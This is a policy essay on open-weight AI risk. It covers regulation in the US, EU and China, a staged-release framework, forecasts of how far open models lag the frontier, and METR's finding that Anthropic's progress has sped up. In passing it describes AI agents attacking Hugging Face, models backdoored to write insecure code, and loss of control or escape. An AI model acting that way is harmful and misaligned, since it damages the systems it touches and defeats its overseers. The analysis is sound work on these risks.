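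Hugging Face's investigation is good evidence that defenders sometimes need an open model. But publishing a model gives it to attackers on the same day, so the overall effect depends on which side can make better use of it.

In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as firmly as the letter does. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and never published.

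He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before models are released. Small developers' less capable models would be exempt, and the tests would be effective only if Chinese developers took part. The chip and distillation measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so he has a commercial interest in his proposals, as the signatories do in theirs.

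The main disagreement is about who benefits from broad access. Amodei thinks attackers may benefit at least as much as defenders. He worries that a capable model could help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions. Testing would settle only part of the virus question, because it can show whether a model would help a terrorist but not how quickly factories could produce a vaccine.

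The letter doesn't say whether mandatory testing would be a premature restriction. Somebody could sign it and still support Amodei's tests.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more sceptical of government action. It argues that the greater risk "right now" is to innovation and liberty, rather than to security, if the government favours one kind of model over another. Open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and a choice of models makes it harder for a government to control what people can learn or do with AI. Cato accepts that cybersecurity matters and that there may be good reasons to discuss Chinese models in certain infrastructure, but it doesn't think these concerns justify treating open models as inherently dangerous.

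Cato wrongly says that Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the attackers were OpenAI's agents. The mistake doesn't affect Cato's point that an open model helped with the investigation. A more serious weakness is that Cato never discusses whether anyone can correct a bad release. Unlike a bad law, which a government can repeal, a dangerous model can't be recalled from the people who have downloaded it.

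### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of the technical documentation it otherwise requires. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A licence that makes large companies negotiate separately, like the ones the House committees describe, may not count as free and open-source.

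The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that limit as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models, including open ones, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

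The gaming card from the earlier examples would take more than 3,000 years to reach the limit, so home training falls far below it. But a model can be quite capable and still stay under the limit. Pretraining the 27-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about a sixth of the limit, and the developer could use 62 trillion tokens before reaching it. As methods improve, more capable models will fall below the same limit. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-FLOP model two years from now with a thirty-sixth of the compute.

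The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code emphasises safeguards before release because developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards. According to Tse and colleagues, anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its systemic risk legally becomes its provider. That gives a business a reason to be careful, but it is hard to see how regulators would find a hobbyist who did the same at home.

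### American and Chinese policy

The United States has no general ban on open models, Chinese or American. Its testing centre, CAISI, evaluates prominent Chinese models and publishes the results. It did this with UK AISI for Kimi K3, but Moonshot, the model's developer, didn't need CAISI's permission to release it.

US officials have mostly tried to discourage the use of Chinese models. A Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. In July, the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over illicit distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government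 hadn't put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist for that reason. Z.ai was already on the blacklist, which limits what Americans may export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

The House committees want to go further by banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They compare the models to the Chinese company Huawei's equipment, which small American telephone carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace such equipment. The committees think AI models could be harder to get rid of, because people can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

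The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This is partly a concern about alignment, since a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps its data private but still depends on how the model tends to behave. For example, if a developer had trained a model to write subtly insecure code in certain situations, the model could cause damage without anyone contacting it afterwards. The committees treat wide availability as a reason to worry more about such behaviour.

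Their recommendations are not law, and Democrats will take control of the House in January. Congress is also considering several bills that could affect open models:

- A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report safety incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that one of its two sponsors is adding audits for recursive self-improvement, and that the other hasn't agreed to the changes.
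- The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act might have the largest effect on open models, because it would make training new models harder for the developers who publish the best open ones. It would not affect models that people already have.

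China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and do less to address the particular dangers of advanced AI. More recently, China's cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues. Such guidance could lead developers to release models more carefully but no less often, which would fit the State Council's goal of spreading Chinese models abroad.

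### Marginal risk and what to compare it with

Any of these governments would need a way to judge the danger of a release before deciding whether to allow it. Many researchers favour marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what already exists. If a search engine gives the same instructions as a model, withholding the model achieves little. Under this standard, developers of harmless models don't have to prove that nobody could ever misuse them.

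How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built nearly as many complete exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, so it seems to add little risk if Mythos is the baseline. But Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected defenders, and criminals could use other strong closed models only with safeguards in place. GLM-5.3 may have added a great deal of risk compared with the models criminals could get. A fair test would therefore compare an open model, without its safeguards, with models that the public can use as they are.

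Small additions can also accumulate, as in the earlier example of a 5% increase per release. Suppose the original risk is 100 units and society can cope with 150. The eighth release brings the risk to 148 and the ninth to 155. The ninth model's developer could truthfully say that it added only 7 units and that most of the increase came from earlier releases. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing each release with a fixed limit as well as with the previous model.

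### A framework for release

Tse and colleagues propose a combination of the two. Their November framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open models. It recommends weighing four things together:

- where people will run the model, and who can supervise it there
- who might misuse it, and with what skills and resources
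- what it could do after determined people had removed its safeguards and trained it further
- how well society could withstand the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for this, so two careful evaluators could disagree. But it does imply that developers should set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones. It also explains why the public isn't safe from amateurs even when modifying a model takes expert skill. One professional team can remove the model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

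Developers then put each model in one of three zones. They may publish a green model in full, because the risk would be acceptable even if people modified it. They should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, and suspend the release of a red one. Under the framework, developers should also review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up, which partly answers the objection to marginal risk.

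The framework is less convincing when it bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier, requiring only light checks for models well below it. If the frontier becomes dangerous enough, a model well below it could still cause a disaster. The framework's fixed red lines should catch such a model, but only if the light checks are good enough to show that it has crossed one.

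GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security companies tested it first, then more people got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights last. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks.

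The stages may have given defenders two weeks, but organisations take much longer than that to update old software. Once the weights are public, the restrictions that made a yellow model tolerable no longer apply. Staged release therefore makes sense only if something improves in the meantime, such as defenders repairing the flaws the model can exploit or the developer finding and fixing a problem.

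The framework covers misuse and accidents but deliberately leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open release makes worse. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open weights increase this danger compared with closed ones. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they keep a red line for models that might escape human control. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with their view, because closed models caused it. However, OpenAI could stop those agents because it still controlled the models. Openness could therefore make loss of control harder to stop, even if it doesn't make it more likely.

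The framework is also voluntary, and Z.ai helped write the standard it will use to judge its own models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people, who could get them elsewhere.

He is right about models that are already public, and about any rule that binds only one country. But for now perhaps a dozen companies can train an open model near the frontier, and nearly all are in the United States or China. Amodei thinks the two governments might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since neither wants an epidemic. If they agreed to test models before release, the agreement could cover most of these companies. It would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and more companies can produce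 such models.

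## What each side predicts

A testing agreement among a dozen companies would cover the models that matter only while those companies stay ahead, and people disagree about how long they will. On the diffusion view, capable models will soon run on everyone's hardware, and the largest developers' lead will shrink until it hardly matters. On the concentration view, the companies with the most computing power will stay ahead, and everyone else will have only older capabilities.

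In the slides *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson sketches two scenarios. If only big models have advanced capabilities, AI becomes a natural monopoly, a few companies or countries dominate, and protecting weights becomes crucial. If small models have those capabilities too, poorer countries get better tools, and so do cybercriminals.

Few people predict specific dates. In June 2026, Pateder forecast that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029 (*Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*). Dborin extrapolated the trend in how far open models lag the frontier and concluded that one would catch up on December 3, 2026 (*Prediction*). On the other side, scaling01 expects Chinese models to keep trailing the US frontier on Epoch AI's index (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

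The table lists these forecasts beside other writers' expectations. An entry marked "inferred" follows from the view, but no named author has committed to it.

| Question | Diffusion view | Concentration view |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the lag be? | Stated by Dborin: zero by December 2026 | Stated by scaling01: on Epoch's index, Chinese models don't catch up |
| What will consumer hardware run? | Stated by Osman: GLM-5.2's level on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. Stated by Pateder: Claude Fable 5's level in 16 GB by early 2029 | Inferred: similar levels at similar dates, with the frontier at least as far ahead as now |
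| What will it cost to reproduce a fixed capability? | Inferred: at least ten times less each year, for small developers as well as large ones | Stated by Pilz and colleagues: less each year, but large developers get each new capability first |
| Will the best open models keep coming? | Stated by Howard: people will copy, steal or retrain whatever companies lock away | Inferred: by the end of 2027, at least one leading Chinese developer keeps its best model closed |
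| What share of AI research will the largest compute owners do? | Inferred: a falling share, as outsiders put open models to work | Inferred: a rising share, because danielms says only the leaders have the models and compute to automate it |
| Where will serious incidents come first? | Inferred: from local copies, which nobody monitors | Stated by antirez: from inside a frontier laboratory |

Both sides expect old capabilities to get cheaper, so a cheap copy of GPT-4 wouldn't support one side over the other. The research question distinguishes them better, but it is hard to answer because nobody publishes the shares needed to do so.

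### Forecasts with dates

Pateder uses scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with separate trends for the frontier, the best open models and the open models that fit on an ordinary laptop. The forecast assumes that open models trail closed ones by about four months on benchmarks. It covers only benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, which would move the date to between mid-2029 and early 2030. Pateder calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out any improvement in laptops, but that may be optimistic given the rise in memory prices.

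Epoch AI's index offers a rough check on these forecasts. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, scored 145.0 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Small models would have to gain about 6 points a year to match Fable 5's score by early 2029, while the frontier has gained 14 a year since September 2024. The Qwen model is too big for a 16 GB laptop, so Pateder's forecast needs somewhat faster progress than that, but not a breakthrough. Osman's forecast for the RTX 5090, which he also calls conservative (AI Engineer, 2026), needs only about 4 points a year.

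scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind in July by the usual backward-looking measure, but also estimated a forward gap, which is how long the followers will take to reach today's frontier. Extending a line through the best Chinese models' scores made this gap much longer. They would reach Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June. On Epoch's index, the Chinese and American lines never meet. But when scaling01 fitted curves to the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027. scaling01 distrusts that index for this purpose, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it and it takes no account of how hard each test is. The disagreement about whether open models will catch up is therefore partly a disagreement about which index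 to extend.

The March date may be too late. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 157.3 points, which is above scaling01's preliminary estimate of 155.5 but within the stated range. Kimi K3.1 Pro also passed Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in November. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with a similar score. If Epoch gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 161 points or more, the followers will have closed the gap in seven months instead of 11.

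### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The concentration view got its best new evidence on November 5, 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain overall and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

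Sceptics had attributed the gains to Anthropic's spending on computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. METR's statement covers only training, though, so the chips that run Claude as a research assistant could still have contributed a lot. The forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. If he is even roughly right, publishing the weights of an equally good model wouldn't let outsiders do research at the same pace.

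METR itself lists reasons to doubt the doubling. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on other work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In quick polls, employees using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team and says METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The redactions are the biggest problem, because they cover most of the evidence METR found most informative.

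Even if the doubling is real, it might not show in the lag for some time, so an unchanged lag is weak evidence against a recent acceleration. Suppose open models are four months behind and both they and the frontier gain 14 points a year. If the frontier's rate then doubles and the open models' rate doesn't, the lag stays at four months for the next four months, because open models are still repeating progress that the frontier made before it sped up. A year after the doubling, the lag has grown to eight months, but the gap in points has quadrupled, from under 5 to nearly 19.

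The use of private models hides it further. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

### How earlier forecasts did

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* added that the lag could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly. The lag did shrink in January 2025, but because of DeepSeek rather than Meta. DeepSeek-R1 came out 34 days after the first closed model to beat its score on Epoch's index, or 130 days after on Raschka's figures. Meta released Llama 4 openly in April, and the better of its two models scored 133.0 on Epoch's index, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 had scored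 in December.

Also in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research. China keeps up by stealing the weights of one of the company's models in early 2027. A critic's reply, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, objects to this focus on a few players when powerful open models are already widely used. It argues that leaving them out would be acceptable if the scenario explained why open models would disappear or how governments would control them.

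The critic was right that open models would stay close enough to matter and that OpenAI would release one that summer. But the critic also called Meta "extremely ideologically committed" to open releases, and within about a year Meta was keeping its best model closed. No frontier developer has confirmed a theft like the one in the scenario, but Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

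Casper made a looser prediction in his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, saying all signs suggested that 2026 would be a very big year for open-weight models and the risks they pose. The part about models held up well, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the year's releases. The part about risks is hard to score because he didn't say what would count. Open models became much better at hacking, but the year's most serious known incident involved closed ones.

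Dborin's forecast was specific enough to test, and it was wrong. On December 3, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's figures and had no successor. The lag has risen and fallen for years, so extending a trend line from a period when it shrank will eventually give a lag of zero, whether or not open models ever catch up.

CFG describes a "Plateau" scenario in which scaling stalls and smaller, cheaper models running locally become dominant by 2027. Local models have improved as much as the scenario requires, but frontier models have kept improving too, so the local models' gains haven't been decisive.

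### What could break the trends

Developers could stop publishing model weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three possibilities for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos: an ordinary open release, a limited release that starts with selected companies, or a secret model that outsiders know only from rumours. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 combined the first two. Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a speech in Shanghai in July, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* debates whether that commitment will last.

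If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing their model weights, forecasts about the lag would fail quickly. Forecasts about home computers would be more likely to hold, because more companies publish good small models, including Google and Meta. Pateder's forecast needs only one of them to publish a strong enough small model by 2029.

The frontier could also pull away from open models. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident. Open developers could also speed up by using AI for research, but they have less compute to run it on. Anthropic says compute already limits Chinese laboratories, and they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export rules and distilling American models. If Anthropic is right, the lag should grow if the United States closes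 the loopholes and makes distillation harder. If the United States does both and the lag is still about three months at the end of 2027, Anthropic has probably overestimated how much those two routes matter.

A jump in efficiency would help everyone only if everyone learned of it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an additional tenfold jump would shorten a household's wait to train a given model by about 1.3 years. Reasoning models are an encouraging precedent for the spread of such advances. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024, and the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anyone could download one, DeepSeek-R1, about four months after OpenAI's release.

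The next such advance may spread more slowly. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most research happens within the frontier laboratories. He defends the redactions partly because they avoid handing others "a roadmap" for going faster, and he also cites commercial advantage. A company can keep an efficient method secret while selling the model made with it, so estimates based on published methods could miss the largest gains.

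### Old capabilities and new ones

The two views can both be right, because they are mostly about different capabilities. The blogger solresol, who admits to being terrible at forecasting, describes a cascade in which a capability appears first in specialised systems, then in frontier models, open models, cheap or free models, on home graphics cards and finally on ordinary office computers. Whether someone sees diffusion or a few companies with something nobody else has depends on which end of the cascade they watch.

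For many purposes, a model behind the frontier is good enough. Pateder couldn't tell that Claude Fable 5 was any better than earlier models at helping with cooking or ordering a burrito bowl, and if a small model can handle such requests, they don't require a frontier model. A two-year-old model is much less useful to a company using AI to build better AI, or to an attacker facing defenders who have the newest model.

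If Pateder is right, a $1,000 laptop will be able to run a model that matches Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold in 2026, by early 2029. If the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year, the leading laboratories' models will by then be about 37 points beyond Fable 5, slightly more than Fable 5's lead over the original GPT-4. Both predictions about access would have come true, but people with laptops would be unable to check what the laboratories' newest models were doing.

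Serious incidents have already come from both local copies of models and an AI developer. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the results. That harm requires only an old capability. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI and involved hundreds of agents running some of the most capable models in existence.
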